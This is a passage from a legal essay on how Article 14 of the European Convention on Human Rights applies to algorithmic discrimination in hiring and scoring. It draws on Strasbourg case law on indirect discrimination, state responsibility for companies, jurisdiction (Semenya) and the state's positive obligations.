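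Wachter concedes that the usual theories of discrimination do not fit these groups. Nobody thinks Safari users are inferior, for example, and they have no history of oppression. She argues for protecting them because, in her view, discrimination law exists to protect people's ability to direct their own lives, which includes getting an education, a job, a loan or a home. To plan for these things, people need criteria that are stable, transparent, sensibly connected to the decision and ethically acceptable. Someone who knows that a university requires good grades can study, but a borrower who doesn't know that the lender measures scrolling speed can't prepare for it.

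The characteristic then limits the borrower much as an inborn trait would, which Wachter calls artificial immutability. This can arise when people do not know that the group exists or get only vague information about it. It can also arise when the criteria change as the system learns, when the data come from behaviour that people cannot control or do not notice, such as eye movements, or when the group does not match any concept that people have.

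Wachter's argument is strong for eye movements but weaker for browsers, because every applicant could switch within minutes if the ministry announced that it preferred Chrome. She replies that transparency does not help people who have no control over a characteristic. But Safari users do have control once they know about the preference, so their real complaint is that the ministry kept it secret.

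Wachter writes mainly about North American and EU law. The EU's equality directives have a closed list of grounds, but Article 14's list is open, so groups created by algorithms have a better chance in Strasbourg. *Clift* helps them considerably, because the Court did not require a status to exist independently of the treatment complained of, and a group that exists only inside a model does not. The insurers' customers could cite *Carson*, which accepted place of residence as a status, since a flat number is part of an address. However, *Carson* concerned people living in another country, which is a much bigger difference than a flat number.

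A Safari user would probably lose after *Shylina*, because the choice of a browser is no more closely tied to who a person is than the choice of a bank. Someone with an unusual typing rhythm has a better claim, because the rhythm comes from the person's own body and is hard to change, and the Court has accepted body size as a status. A claim based on belonging to a cluster built from hundreds of signals is the least promising, especially if the cluster's membership changes whenever the provider retrains the model. *Clift* still requires a characteristic by which people "are distinguishable from one another", and nobody could name the characteristic that members of such a cluster share.

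The main objection to going further is that if every group had a status, every classification would need a justification and judges would have to review each one. All rules sort people. A closing date separates early applicants from late ones, and a ranking model may create thousands of groups that no human chose.

One answer is that the state could need only a light justification. In *Bah v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the Court said that the nature of the status affects how much discretion the state has, and that differences based on immigration status require less weighty reasons than those based on nationality because immigration status involves an element of choice. Treating people differently because of their browser would require very little justification, and asking a ministry for one sensible reason before it rejects people does not seem excessive.

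But such light protection is of little use. The ministry could reply that Chrome users had done slightly better in the job, and a court that gave the ministry wide latitude might accept this. People in such groups will usually have a better chance if they look for an overlap with a recognised ground. If the system marks down slow or uneven typing, for example, it will probably mark down people with a hand tremor, who could complain of discrimination based on disability.

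### Aims and the strength of the reasons

The ministry wants to find capable staff without spending weeks reading CVs, and a court would almost certainly accept that aim. But it would not accept every argument based on convenience. In *Darby v. Sweden* (1990), Sweden reserved a church tax exemption for registered residents and defended this partly on the ground that including others would complicate the procedure. The Court found no legitimate aim behind the restriction.

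The state also has to show a link between the aim and the difference in treatment. Turkey failed to do so when it argued that married women had to take their husbands' surnames to preserve family unity. Similarly, the ministry cannot justify its software's lower scores for women by pointing to the time saved in ranking CVs, because the software would save time without scoring women lower.

Proportionality requires a fair balance between the interests of the community and the rights of the individual. The Court checks that balance less closely when states have a wide margin of appreciation, meaning more room to decide for themselves. The width of the margin depends on the ground for the difference in treatment and the subject matter.

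| Ground or subject | What the state has to show | Example from the case law |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin | Nothing will do if it was the sole or decisive reason | Russian police stopping a Chechen at a checkpoint |
| Sex, sexual orientation, birth outside marriage, nationality | Very weighty reasons | Parental leave for Russian servicewomen but not servicemen |
| Disability | Strong reasons, as the margin is much narrower than usual | Serbia denying blind chess players the awards it gave sighted ones |
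| Age | Often only relevant and sufficient reasons | An age limit of 35 for recruits to a Spanish police force |
| Economic and social policy | A choice not "manifestly without reasonable foundation" | Greece restructuring its public debt during the financial crisis |

The wide margin for economic policy rests on the idea that national authorities know their society better than an international judge does. Tax and pension rules have to draw lines somewhere, and Strasbourg judges are no better placed to draw them. This reasoning is much less persuasive when a state draws the line by sex, because the state may be relying on an old assumption about men's and women's roles rather than on special knowledge of local needs.

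The Court also considers whether European states agree on the issue, as they now do about treating children born outside marriage equally, and whether the group has suffered from prejudice. It left states little room to single out people with HIV because they have suffered from prejudice.

The subject of a case and the ground of discrimination can call for different margins. In the Spanish police case, a 2024 judgment under Protocol No. 12, the Court gave the state a wide margin because the dispute concerned age and access to public employment. The woman's case also concerns public employment, but the ground is sex. Judging by the Russian parental leave case, where the Court rejected even a national security justification, the ministry would need very weighty reasons.

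### When a neutral rule works like a proxy

The example so far assumes that the ministry's system uses sex directly. It is more likely to use a neutral factor that correlates with sex, and the woman would then have to show indirect discrimination. Under Article 14, indirect discrimination occurs when a general measure in neutral terms has disproportionately harmful effects on a particular group without an objective and reasonable justification, even if the state did not intend those effects.

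The best precedent is *Biao v. Denmark* (2016), which concerned a family reunification rule. Ousmane Biao was born in Togo, moved to Denmark in 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2002. In 2003 he married a Ghanaian woman, and they applied for her to live with him in Denmark. The authorities refused because the couple's combined ties to Denmark were not stronger than their ties to another country.

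Denmark had extended this requirement to its own citizens in 2002, and soon found it was keeping out Danes who had married while living abroad. From January 2004 it therefore exempted anyone who had been a Danish citizen for at least 28 years. A person born Danish qualified at 28, even if they had lived in Denmark only briefly. Someone who became a citizen at 28 had to wait until 56 for the exemption, although the government said such people could usually meet the ordinary requirement after about three years.

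The majority of the Danish Supreme Court saw a difference in treatment based only on length of citizenship and considered it justified. The seven-judge Chamber that first heard the case in Strasbourg agreed and classed length of citizenship as an "other status" (Strasbourg Observers, 2016).

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It asked Denmark how many people had benefited from the exemption and how many of them were ethnically Danish, but the government had no such figures. The judges then considered the terms of the rule and thought it reasonable to assume that most people who had been citizens from birth were of Danish ethnic origin and most who became citizens later were not. Some foreigners raised in Denmark also benefited, but this did not change the overall effect.

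Because the rule disadvantaged people of foreign ethnic origin, Denmark had to justify it with compelling or very weighty reasons unrelated to ethnic origin, but it failed to do so. The Court did not need to decide whether Denmark intended this effect.

The 28-year rule resembles a predictive model with a single variable. Denmark used years of citizenship to predict whether a foreign spouse would integrate, and thereby sorted people largely by ethnic origin. Similarly, if the ministry's system uses unbroken employment to predict who will do the job well, it will sort applicants partly by sex. Labyk (2026), in *Algorithmic Discrimination as a Threat to Digital Human Rights*, expects most algorithmic discrimination to be indirect, because software has no intentions and often works through proxies.

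*D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007) is an even closer parallel in one respect, because the state used a scoring tool. Czech schools gave children tests of intellectual capacity designed with the majority population in mind. Roma children tended to score worse, and a disproportionate number ended up in special schools for children with learning disabilities. The Court found indirect discrimination, although every child had taken the same tests.

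The outcome in *Biao* depended on how the judges described the difference in treatment. A difference based on length of citizenship needed only an ordinary justification, but one based on ethnic origin needed a very strong one. The ministry would argue that its system distinguishes by continuity of employment, while the woman would argue that it distinguishes by sex. *Biao* supports her, but it concerned ethnic origin, so she would have to persuade the court to apply an equally strict standard to indirect sex discrimination.

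A dissenting opinion in *Biao*, reproduced on Lexploria, warned the Court against finding that a law distinguishes by criteria that neither its text nor its preparatory documents mention. This is a fair concern about a statute that a parliament has debated, but it has little force for a model, which may have no published text or debate behind it and may use criteria that nobody chose.

In *Biao*, the judges could read the Danish rule and work out who would benefit. But judges can learn very little about how a model with hundreds of variables affects women by reading it, so the woman will probably need statistics.

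### What accuracy can justify

The ministry's most natural defence is that the system predicts well, and accuracy is some evidence of a link between the treatment and the aim. In *Biao*, the Court called Denmark's arguments about when a citizen's ties become strong enough "rather speculative". A ministry that had tested its model on real employees could answer that criticism.

However, the significance of a model's accuracy depends on what it predicts. If it predicts whom the ministry's managers would have hired, and those managers undervalued women, a more accurate model will reproduce their bias more closely. A model can also have high overall accuracy but a much higher error rate for women than for men.

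Even a sound prediction about a group may be wrong about one of its members. In *Carvalho Pinto de Sousa Morais v. Portugal* (2017), a botched operation had left a woman unable to have sex, and a Portuguese court reduced her damages partly because she was 50 and already had two children. The European Court of Human Rights found discrimination based on sex and age, and criticised the Portuguese judges for relying on a general assumption without checking whether it was true of her.

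Nobody at the ministry opened the woman's CV, and Denmark made a similar mistake with Biao. Under the 28-year rule, it did not matter that he had lived there for more than ten years, spoke the language, had worked for more than six years and had a Danish son.

Article 14 allows some generalisations. The Spanish police force could refuse recruits over 35 because physical fitness tends to decline during a career, even though some older applicants are fitter than younger ones. A well-tested model that disadvantages people by age might be justified in the same way. But if ethnic origin is the decisive reason for a decision, the decision cannot be justified, however accurate the model is.

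Sex is the difficult case. Suppose the ministry proves that people with career gaps leave the job sooner on average, and that most of those people are women. The judgments against Denmark and Portugal and the one on Russian parental leave do not settle how Article 14 applies when such a generalisation is true, because they concerned speculation, stereotypes and untested assumptions.

Philosophers also disagree about this. Wachter reports Deborah Hellman's view that people should not use data, even accurate data, in ways that compound an earlier injustice, as when an insurer holds a history of domestic abuse against the victim. Others reply that it is unreasonable to make individual decision-makers compensate for wrongs they did not commit, and that compensation should come through reparations instead. This reply has some force for a private employer but little for a ministry, because a ministry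 is part of the state that would owe the reparations.

A court could often avoid the philosophical question by asking what the ministry would lose by using a different model. Suppose 80 of every 100 people the system shortlists turn out to be suitable, compared with 79 for a version that ignores career gaps and shortlists qualified women as often as qualified men. One extra suitable candidate in a hundred is hardly a very weighty reason for putting women at a disadvantage. If the figure fell from 80 to 50, the ministry would have a serious argument, provided that "suitable" meant good at the job and not merely likely to stay.

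The ministry would also have to show what safeguards it had in place. In *Oršuš and Others v. Croatia* (2010), the Court accepted that schools may put children who speak the language of instruction poorly in separate classes, but it required appropriate safeguards where such a measure affects only or mainly one ethnic group. By analogy, the ministry should have compared the scores of men and women before it relied on the system, and it should have had recruiters read a sample of the low-ranked CVs. Reading all of them would defeat the purpose of the system, but a sample might have included the woman's CV or others like it.

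## Why a company cannot be taken to the Strasbourg Court

If a ministry turns the woman down, she can complain in Strasbourg about the rejection. In the original case the employer is a private company, so she can complain only about something the state did or failed to do. This difference follows from two articles of the Convention.

Under Article 1, the states that joined the Convention "shall secure" its rights to everyone within their jurisdiction, whatever their nationality. This duty falls on states alone. Under Article 34, people, groups and non-governmental organisations may apply to the Court only if they allege that one of the "High Contracting Parties", the treaty's term for those states, has violated their own rights. A company cannot become a party to the treaty, because only Council of Europe members and the EU may join.

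If the woman named her employer on the application form, the Court would declare the complaint inadmissible *ratione personae*, meaning that it is against the wrong party. The European Court of Human Rights' *Practical guide on admissibility criteria* (2026) gives complaints against an individual as an example. It does not list companies separately, but its general rule excludes them too, because a state must have committed the violation or be in some way responsible for it. The judges check this even if the government does not object.

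Companies can, however, bring complaints to the Strasbourg Court. The American firm Rambus brought a case against Germany about patent proceedings in Europe, and Google has brought one against Russia. The woman could never complain to the Court about her employer, but if she sued it in a national court and the employer did not get a fair trial, the employer could complain about the state.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

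A state cannot avoid its duties by acting through a company. To decide whether a body's conduct is the state's, the Court draws on its case law about which bodies count as "non-governmental" under Article 34. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Business and Human Rights* (2026), the judges consider:

- whether the body exists under public or private law;
- whether it performs a public function or does ordinary business;
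- whether it has a monopoly or works in a heavily regulated market;
- how much of it the state owns;
- how closely the state supervises and controls it.

No single factor decides whether an organisation counts as governmental. The Iranian state owned all of the Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines, but the Court treated the company as non-governmental because it had no special public powers and was subject to company law and the ordinary courts. The Court treated Ljubljanska banka, a state-owned Slovenian bank, as governmental. Providing a public service does not by itself make an organisation governmental. Austria's public broadcaster could bring a case against Austria because it had its own budget and a sufficiently independent governing body.

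If a state-owned company lacks real independence from the state, the state may be held responsible for the company's actions. Most of the cases concern unpaid debts, but the Court has applied the same principle to such a company's use of patented inventions. Nothing in that reasoning would exclude the use of hiring software.

A state may also be responsible for a private body to which it has delegated a public task. In *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment at an independent school, the Court held that a state cannot absolve itself of its obligations by delegating them to private bodies or individuals. It later held Romania responsible for the decisions of the national lawyers' union, which had struck a lawyer off, because the union could make rules, pursued aims of general interest, and had its decisions reviewed by administrative courts. By contrast,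 Russia was not directly responsible for a dishonest bankruptcy liquidator, because the liquidator worked largely independently of the state.

A person can sue some companies in a British court for breaching Article 14, although the same companies could not be respondents in Strasbourg. Section 6 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with Convention rights, which include Article 14. The section treats anyone "certain of whose functions are functions of a public nature" as a public authority, except for acts that are private in nature.

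Deciding which functions are public is difficult. British judges look at whether the body receives public money for the function, exercises statutory powers, takes the place of central or local government, or provides a public service. In *YL v. Birmingham City Council* (2007), the House of Lords held by three to two that a private care home was not performing a public function when it looked after a resident whom the council had placed there and largely paid for. The majority reasoned that the home was a business working under contract and that the council's duty was to arrange care, not to provide it. The minority gave more weight to the fact that the state had taken responsibility for seeing that such people received care. Parliament reversed the result for publicly arranged care the following year, but the judgment still matters for other contractors.

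### One scoring product, three customers

Suppose a software firm sells a product that predicts how reliably people will meet their obligations, and the product scores single mothers lower than other people with similar records. A municipal welfare office uses the score to decide whose benefits to suspend while it checks for fraud. A contractor running a job programme for the office uses the score to allocate training places, and a private bank uses it to refuse loans.

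The welfare office is the easy case because it is part of the state, so the suspension is the state's act, whoever wrote the software. The office could not defend itself by saying it had only followed a score it did not understand. Welfare benefits usually come within the property article, so a claimant could rely on Article 14 in Strasbourg.

Whether the state is responsible for the contractor's acts depends on what the contractor has the power to do. If the law makes the programme compulsory and lets the contractor cut the benefits of people who miss appointments, it exercises a public power over people who cannot go elsewhere, and the state should be responsible for its acts under *Costello-Roberts*. If it only offers voluntary courses that the office helps to fund, the argument is much weaker. A British court would apply the public-function test, and *YL* suggests that a contract and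 public money would not be enough to meet it. When the same contractor uses the product to choose its own receptionist, it is acting privately, as any employer would.

The bank's refusal is not the state's act. Heavy market regulation is one of the factors on the Court's list, and it applies to banks, but none of the others applies to a privately owned bank that chooses its own borrowers. If the state owned the bank and directed its lending policy, a rejected borrower could argue that the refusal was the state's act, though she would still have to show that the refusal fell within the ambit of a Convention right.

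A single mother may therefore have a direct complaint about her benefits but not about her loan, even though the same product gave her the same score. There is some justification for this difference, because she can apply to another bank but not to another welfare office. If every bank bought the product, that justification would largely disappear, but the legal position would stay the same because the Court's list does not include the number of private companies making the same decision.

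The Council of Europe took the same approach in its newer treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. According to a draft of the Council of Europe's *Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), that treaty covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. Each state can choose to apply the treaty's rules to other private actors or take "other appropriate measures".

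### Rules made by a private body abroad

The woman's employer bought its system from a provider that may be in another country. Article 1 covers only people within a state's jurisdiction. This limit can matter a great deal when a private body in one country makes rules that affect someone in another, as it did in Caster Semenya's case.

Semenya is a South African runner who won Olympic gold over 800 metres in 2012 and 2016. In 2018 the body now called World Athletics, a private association based in Monaco, issued new rules for women with certain differences of sex development. They had to keep their testosterone below 5 nanomoles per litre for at least six months before competing in women's races from 400 metres to a mile, and for as long as they wanted to keep competing in them. Semenya refused to take hormones to lower her testosterone.

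Under the rules, disputes went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private body in Lausanne, which rejected her challenge in 2019. She appealed to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which could review the substance of the award only for compatibility with public policy, an even narrower test than arbitrariness. She lost again in 2020 and complained to Strasbourg about Switzerland, relying on Article 14 among other provisions.

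In July 2023 a seven-judge Chamber found, by four votes to three, that Switzerland had violated Article 14 together with Article 8. On jurisdiction, the majority reasoned that bringing a civil action in a state's courts creates a link with that state, even if the events happened elsewhere. It added that professional sportswomen would otherwise risk having no access to the Strasbourg Court, because compulsory arbitration kept them out of the ordinary courts. *Righting the Lex Sportiva*, a June 2025 article on the accountability of private bodies that govern across borders, read the judgment as settling that Switzerland's jurisdiction extended to such cases.

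A month later the Grand Chamber overturned this part of the ruling, declaring the complaints under Articles 8, 13 and 14 inadmissible by 13 votes to 4. The European Court of Human Rights (2025) explained that jurisdiction is essentially territorial and that Switzerland had no territorial link with Semenya, the adoption of the rules or their effects on her. She lived in South Africa and had not argued that the rules had kept her out of a competition in Switzerland. The judges found no precedent for the Chamber's view that an appeal to a national court brings the underlying complaint about private life or discrimination within that state's jurisdiction.

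In Semenya's case against Switzerland, the judges relied on a case about the NATO airstrikes on Belgrade in 1999. Relatives of the dead had sued Italy in the Italian courts. Their lawsuit obliged Italy to give them a fair hearing but did not bring the deaths within its jurisdiction. In the same way, Switzerland owed Semenya a fair hearing under Article 6, and the judges held by 15 votes to 2 that she had not had one. The European Court of Human Rights' *Semenya v. Switzerland Q&A* (2025) explains that her case needed a "particularly rigorous examination" because the governing body had imposed the arbitration on her and the dispute concerned rights that Swiss law treats as fundamental.

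Switzerland had warned that the Chamber's approach would lead to a kind of universal jurisdiction, and that the arbitration court might move to a country outside the Convention. The British government, which intervened, made a similar point about commercial arbitration in London. These are serious objections, but the ruling leaves a gap. Although an athlete in Semenya's position can now insist that the Swiss judges examine her discrimination claim properly, she cannot ask Strasbourg whether the rule they upheld discriminates. Hinz (2025), in *The ECtHR's Final Ruling in Semenya v Switzerland*, suggests that the ruling could be seen as a step back, and a commentary on Strasbourg Observers (2025) describes it as a lost chance to protect athletes worldwide.

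*Semenya* is less of an obstacle for the rejected job applicant than it first appears. She lives in the country she would complain against, and both the job and the employer are there, so she is within that state's jurisdiction even if the provider trained the model in California. The state has full power over the employer that chose to use the system, although it may have little power over the provider.

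Strasbourg could not hear a complaint against the provider's home country if that were the United States, which is not a party to the Convention. If the provider were Norwegian, the woman would have to show that she came within Norway's jurisdiction even though she neither lived nor applied for a job there. She could cite the earlier case of the football official Michel Platini, in which the Court accepted Swiss jurisdiction. The Grand Chamber distinguished it from Semenya's partly because FIFA, which had punished Platini, is a Swiss body with its seat in Switzerland. But FIFA had punished Platini for his conduct as its own vice-president, whereas the Norwegian firm only sold a product to the woman's employer. If she sued the firm in Norway, the Norwegian courts would owe her a fair hearing, but *Semenya* suggests that the lawsuit alone would not bring her other Convention complaints within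 Norway's jurisdiction.

The reverse situation is still unsettled. Suppose a company in Berlin uses its system to reject a woman in Nairobi who applied to work remotely. She feels the effects in Kenya, but the company made the decision in Germany, which creates a kind of territorial link that was missing in Semenya. It is hard to predict whether that link would be enough.

### The Court's refusal to adopt a general theory

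In *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights had an opportunity to say how far the Convention reaches into dealings between private parties. VgT, a Swiss animal protection association, had made a television commercial in reply to the meat industry's advertising. It showed a sow and her piglets in a forest, then pigs in small pens, and urged viewers to eat less meat. In January 1994 the private company that handled advertising for the national broadcaster refused to show it because of its "clear political character".

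The Swiss government argued that the dispute was between two private parties and that the company was free to choose its contracts. The company had also given commercial reasons, including that nobody could oblige it to show advertisements that damaged its business.

The Court still held Switzerland responsible, but on a narrow ground. Both the company and the Swiss Federal Court had relied on a statute that banned political advertising on radio and television, so Swiss law had "made lawful the treatment" the association complained about. The Court found a violation of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, but not of Article 14.

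The judges did not consider it "desirable, let alone necessary, to elaborate a general theory" of how far Convention guarantees should extend to relations between private individuals. This was a sensible way to decide a case about one statute. Broadcasters, landlords and employers differ a great deal, and a formula that suited all of them would probably have been too vague to use. But without a general theory, neither companies nor the people they turn away can tell in advance when the state will be held responsible for a private refusal.

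*VgT* is most useful where the law itself leads to the discriminatory result. If a statute required banks to include applicants' nationality in their credit scores, a rejected borrower could complain about the statute, and it would hardly matter that a private bank had applied it. The woman's case is different because her country's law forbids employers to discriminate by sex. She might still rely on *VgT* if the highest national court interpreted that law as allowing the ranking, since the Strasbourg Court considered Swiss law as the Federal Court had interpreted it. Otherwise she has to argue that the state failed to meet a positive obligation to protect her.

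### Should the Convention bind powerful companies directly?

Some lawyers think this route through the state is outdated. They may mean that Strasbourg should hear complaints against companies, which would require amending the Convention. Or they may mean, more modestly, that national courts should let people rely on Convention rights against companies. Article 34 does not prevent this, because it governs only complaints to Strasbourg. Irish courts have accepted since 1965 that rights in the Irish constitution can bind private parties. In *VgT*, the Swiss government told the Strasbourg Court that Switzerland's Federal Court applied Convention rights "horizontally" between private persons.

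The case for direct effect starts from the claim that companies can harm people's rights as badly as states can. *How to Tame the ‘Digital’ Shrew* (2025), a chapter on social media platforms, points out that John Locke's natural rights bound everyone, and that lawyers came to focus on the state only as it accumulated power. The chapter draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that rights come before duties, so an existing right can create new duties when circumstances change. On this view, the woman's right not to suffer discrimination stays the same, but her employer now has a duty to respect it, as the state does.

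The claim about harm is true of some companies. A platform that removes someone's account may silence them more effectively than a local authority could. But the claim is much less true of an employer with one vacancy, and any rule for "powerful" companies would need a test of power. Raz's argument also does not show that a court, rather than a parliament, should impose a new duty, even if changed circumstances justify one.

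The next premise is that victims need a remedy, and the Chamber relied on something like it in *Semenya*. This argument is strong for an athlete whose only route is arbitration in Lausanne, but weaker for the rejected job applicant, who can already sue the employer for compensation under national equality law. Her main difficulty is getting evidence about the system, and a new right against the same defendant would not by itself give her any.

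Supporters can also argue that duties on states work too slowly. In the two Swiss cases, VgT waited more than seven years for a judgment after the refusal of its commercial, and Semenya waited more than seven after the publication of the rules. A provider could replace a hiring model many times in that period. However, adding companies as respondents in Strasbourg would only add to the Court's backlog. The delay is a reason to allow direct claims in national courts, which could order the employer to stop using the system sooner.

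A company cannot be taken to the Strasbourg Court because Article 1 of the Convention places obligations only on states and Article 34 allows applications only against them. Some opponents of applying Convention rights to companies think that this also settles the matter in national courts. In *The Human Rights Act and Private Law* (2000), the English judge Richard Buxton argued that the content of Convention rights makes them rights against the state, so a national statute cannot turn them into rights against a neighbour or an employer. The administrative lawyer William Wade argued instead that courts are public authorities under the Human Rights Act and must therefore uphold Convention rights whoever the defendant is. British judges have not gone as far as Wade, but they have used the Convention to develop existing private law.

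A related objection is that governments consented to a treaty about their own conduct, and have usually decided against going further when they considered it. The drafters of Protocol No. 12 rejected a general duty to prevent all discrimination between private persons, and the 2024 AI treaty leaves each state to decide how to deal with companies. It would be odd for judges to read into the 1950 Convention an obligation that governments declined to include in the AI treaty. This objection is weaker in a country whose own parliament or constitution has given the rights wider effect.

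Applying the Convention to companies could create legal uncertainty, because its tests are designed for cases against states. Under Article 8, for instance, an interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society". It is unclear what a small company would have to prove to show that a hiring decision was necessary in a democratic society. Courts could adapt the tests over time, but until then companies would not know what they had to do to comply.

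Companies also have Convention rights of their own, including property and freedom of expression. Dopplinger (2021), in *Legal Persons as Bearers of Rights Under the ECHR*, notes that Austria readily extends constitutional rights to companies. If the Convention bound a company directly, a judge would have to weigh the company's rights against the applicant's. The Swiss government asked the Court to do this in *VgT*, where it defended the broadcaster's freedom to choose what to show. Employment law already restricts whom a company may reject and why, and it is not generally thought to have cost employers their autonomy. This weakens the argument, made by some opponents of binding companies directly, that freedom in private life requires leaving private choices alone. It is also awkward for companies to claim the Convention's protection while objecting in principle to any duty under it.

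A parliament can exempt small firms, shift the burden of proof, require tests before a system goes into use and set up an authority to check them. A judge with only the words of Article 14 and one dispute to decide can do little of this. The American law professor John Knox, in *Horizontal Human Rights Law* (2008), found that human rights treaties mostly leave governments to specify what private parties owe one another. The legal theorist Mattias Kumm, however, argues that private law also rests on political choices, and that courts should therefore review it for compatibility with constitutional rights. *How to Tame the ‘Digital’ Shrew* cites this argument in support of direct effect, but it seems to support only review of the law itself. If the fault lies in a political choice, a court can correct the law that embodies it, as the House of Lords did with the Rent Act, without placing a new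 duty on the company.

Direct effect would therefore add little in the woman's case, because legislatures have already forbidden employers to discriminate by sex. It would matter more to a borrower whom a bank rejects for a characteristic that no equality statute lists, such as typing rhythm. Article 14's open list might cover that borrower, but Article 14 does not bind the bank.

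## The state's duty to protect people from discrimination by companies

Before the European Court of Human Rights, the woman would have to rely on a positive obligation, meaning a duty on the state to protect her from the employer, beyond its duty not to discriminate itself. The Court first developed such obligations under other articles. For example, it reasoned that "respect" for private life under Article 8 sometimes requires a state to step in between private parties. In *Ortega Ortega v. Spain* (2025), the Court repeated that Article 14 can impose positive obligations too.

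A state can fail in this duty if its law has a gap, if its courts mishandle a claim, or if a judge interprets a private document, such as a will, in a discriminatory way.

### Gaps in the law

Arthur Redfearn drove a bus in Bradford for Serco, a private company, and many of his passengers were of Asian origin. In June 2004 he won a council seat for the British National Party, a far-right party that then admitted only white members. Serco dismissed him the same month, citing health and safety. Employees in Britain normally needed a year's service to claim unfair dismissal, and Redfearn had less. The law made exceptions for some dismissals, such as those over pregnancy, but not for those over political opinion. Redfearn sued for race discrimination instead and lost.

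The Strasbourg Court found a violation by four votes to three, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Human rights victory for BNP bus driver* (2012). It decided the case under Article 11, which protects freedom of association, and did not examine Article 14 separately. According to Strasbourg Observers, the Court was troubled that British law ruled out any weighing of the employer's and employee's interests during the first year of a job. The judges did not hold that Serco had to keep Redfearn on. British law had prevented him from bringing an unfair dismissal claim, though he might well have lost one.

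The Court left the solution to the United Kingdom, but said it could either add another exception to the one-year rule or create a separate claim for discrimination on grounds of political opinion (quoted in Employment Cases Update's *Redfearn v The United Kingdom*, 2012). The dissenting judges agreed that Parliament could have drawn the line elsewhere, but thought its choice fell within the state's wide margin of appreciation (opinion on Lexploria). Parliament added the exception in 2013.

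A gap like this is unlikely to affect the woman, because EU countries must give job applicants a claim for sex discrimination. But the reasoning could apply to rules that stop a claim before a judge considers it. Suppose applicants have three months from the rejection to sue, and the woman learns only a year later, from a newspaper, that the system scored women lower. The Court generally accepts time limits, but it might not accept one that always runs out before the victims of a hidden system can discover the discrimination.

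### A ban that the courts do not enforce

When the management of Kaliningrad's port turned against the Dockers' Union of Russia, the Trade Union Act already prohibited discrimination against union members, and the Civil Code let people sue to protect their rights.

The union held a two-week strike in October 1997. The private port company then moved most of the strikers into separate teams. The dockers said that these teams got the worst-paid work and that their income fell by at least half. Of the 89 dockers who failed a safety test in 1998, 79 were union members by the union's count and 44 by the government's. Union membership fell from 290 in 1999 to 24 in December 2001.

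The dockers won several narrow claims over withheld bonuses, reprimands and unlawful dismissals. But in March 2000 a district court dismissed their claim that this treatment was discriminatory, because they had not proved that the managers intended to discriminate. On appeal, the regional court decided that only a criminal court could establish discrimination, and that a company could not be a criminal defendant. Prosecutors had already declined to open a case against the managing director because they found no direct intent.

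In *Danilenkov and Others v. Russia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 14 together with Article 11. The dockers and the Russian government disagreed about whether the state had controlled the port company, but the Court did not need to settle this, because Russia was responsible either way if its law had failed to protect the dockers. States must have a judicial system that provides "real and effective protection against anti-union discrimination". A criminal prosecution could not provide it, because prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a key manager directly intended to discriminate, and the victims played only a minor part in the proceedings. A civil court could have examined the whole relationship between the dockers and the company, including the combined effect of the company's measures.

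This is probably the Court's most useful judgment for people who complain about software. A ranking system has no intentions, and the people who built and bought it may never have thought about women. If national courts required proof that someone at the company meant to disadvantage women, most claims about a model trained on past data would fail, however large the gap in scores. But the dockers described a deliberate campaign, and the Court criticised a criminal standard of proof. It did not say that civil courts may never require proof of intent. The woman would therefore also have to rely on the cases on indirect discrimination, such as *Biao*, in which the Court did not need to decide what Denmark had intended.

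### Courts that do not weigh both sides

Even when a court hears a discrimination claim, it may not protect the victim. In *I.B. v. Greece* (2013), a man worked for a jewellery manufacturer with seventy employees. In February 2005, while on leave, he tested positive for HIV, and his colleagues found out. His employer brought in a doctor, who explained to the staff how people catch the virus and tried to reassure them. The employer also considered moving him to another department and offered to help him start his own business. But 33 employees signed a letter demanding his dismissal, and she dismissed him two days before he was due back.

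The Athens Court of Appeal ruled for him, finding that his colleagues' fears had no scientific basis and that his illness did not affect his work. Greece's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the ruling in 2009. It reasoned that the employer had acted without ill will and that the dismissal was justified because it restored peace in the company, where staff were worried about an "extremely serious and contagious illness".

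The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 14 together with Article 8. Because the case concerned HIV, Greece had only a narrow margin of appreciation. Greece's Court of Cassation had relied on a plainly wrong idea of how the virus spreads and had not explained why the employer's interests outweighed the employee's. The Greek government argued that it could not ask more of a private individual who had tried to help. That may be fair to the employer, but the European Court was reviewing the Greek courts' reasoning.

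An employer could defend a ranking system in much the same way. Suppose the system learned to rank women lower because the company's clients had given female staff worse ratings. The employer might say it has nothing against women and only wants to keep its clients. A national court that accepted this without asking whether the ratings reflected the quality of the work would repeat the Greek court's mistake.

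*Ortega Ortega* is closer to the woman's case, because the ground was sex and the employer was a private company. Maria de la Peña Ortega Ortega ran the finance department of a company that provided administrative services to a bank. In 2017 her annual salary was €33,672, while the other department heads, all men, earned between €43,000 and €49,000. She had complained within the company for years. On 6 April 2017 she brought an official claim for sex discrimination, using her colleagues' pay figures, which she could see because she oversaw the payroll. Less than four weeks later, the company dismissed her for misusing personal data.

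An employment tribunal in Málaga relied on those figures to find that the company had discriminated against her, and ordered it to pay €35,000. In 2019 another Málaga tribunal upheld her dismissal for using the figures. It did not see the dismissal as a reprisal, because the company had never punished her for her earlier complaints.

In December 2025 the Strasbourg Court unanimously found a violation of Article 14 together with Article 8, and the judgment became final in May 2026. The judges saw nothing wrong with Spanish law, which prohibits both pay discrimination and reprisals. They criticised the way the courts had applied it. The earlier complaints proved little, because they had stayed inside the company and had not alleged sex discrimination. The Spanish courts also gave too little weight to:

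- the years of discrimination and the company's failure to respond to her complaints;
- her reason for using the data, which was to prove her claim;
- the small number of people who received the data;
- the severity of the penalty.

Above all, they had not considered that the dismissal cancelled out the protection she had won in the other case.

Önder (2026), in *Article 14 and Equal Pay*, describes the judgment as the Court's first detailed examination of pay discrimination between women and men. She also notes that the Court did not draw a clear line between using confidential information to support a discrimination claim and disclosing it unlawfully. National courts must draw it case by case. An employee who copies score data from a hiring system to help rejected applicants therefore cannot be sure of protection, particularly because Ortega Ortega was pursuing her own claim and this employee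 would not be.

### Wills, contracts and other private documents

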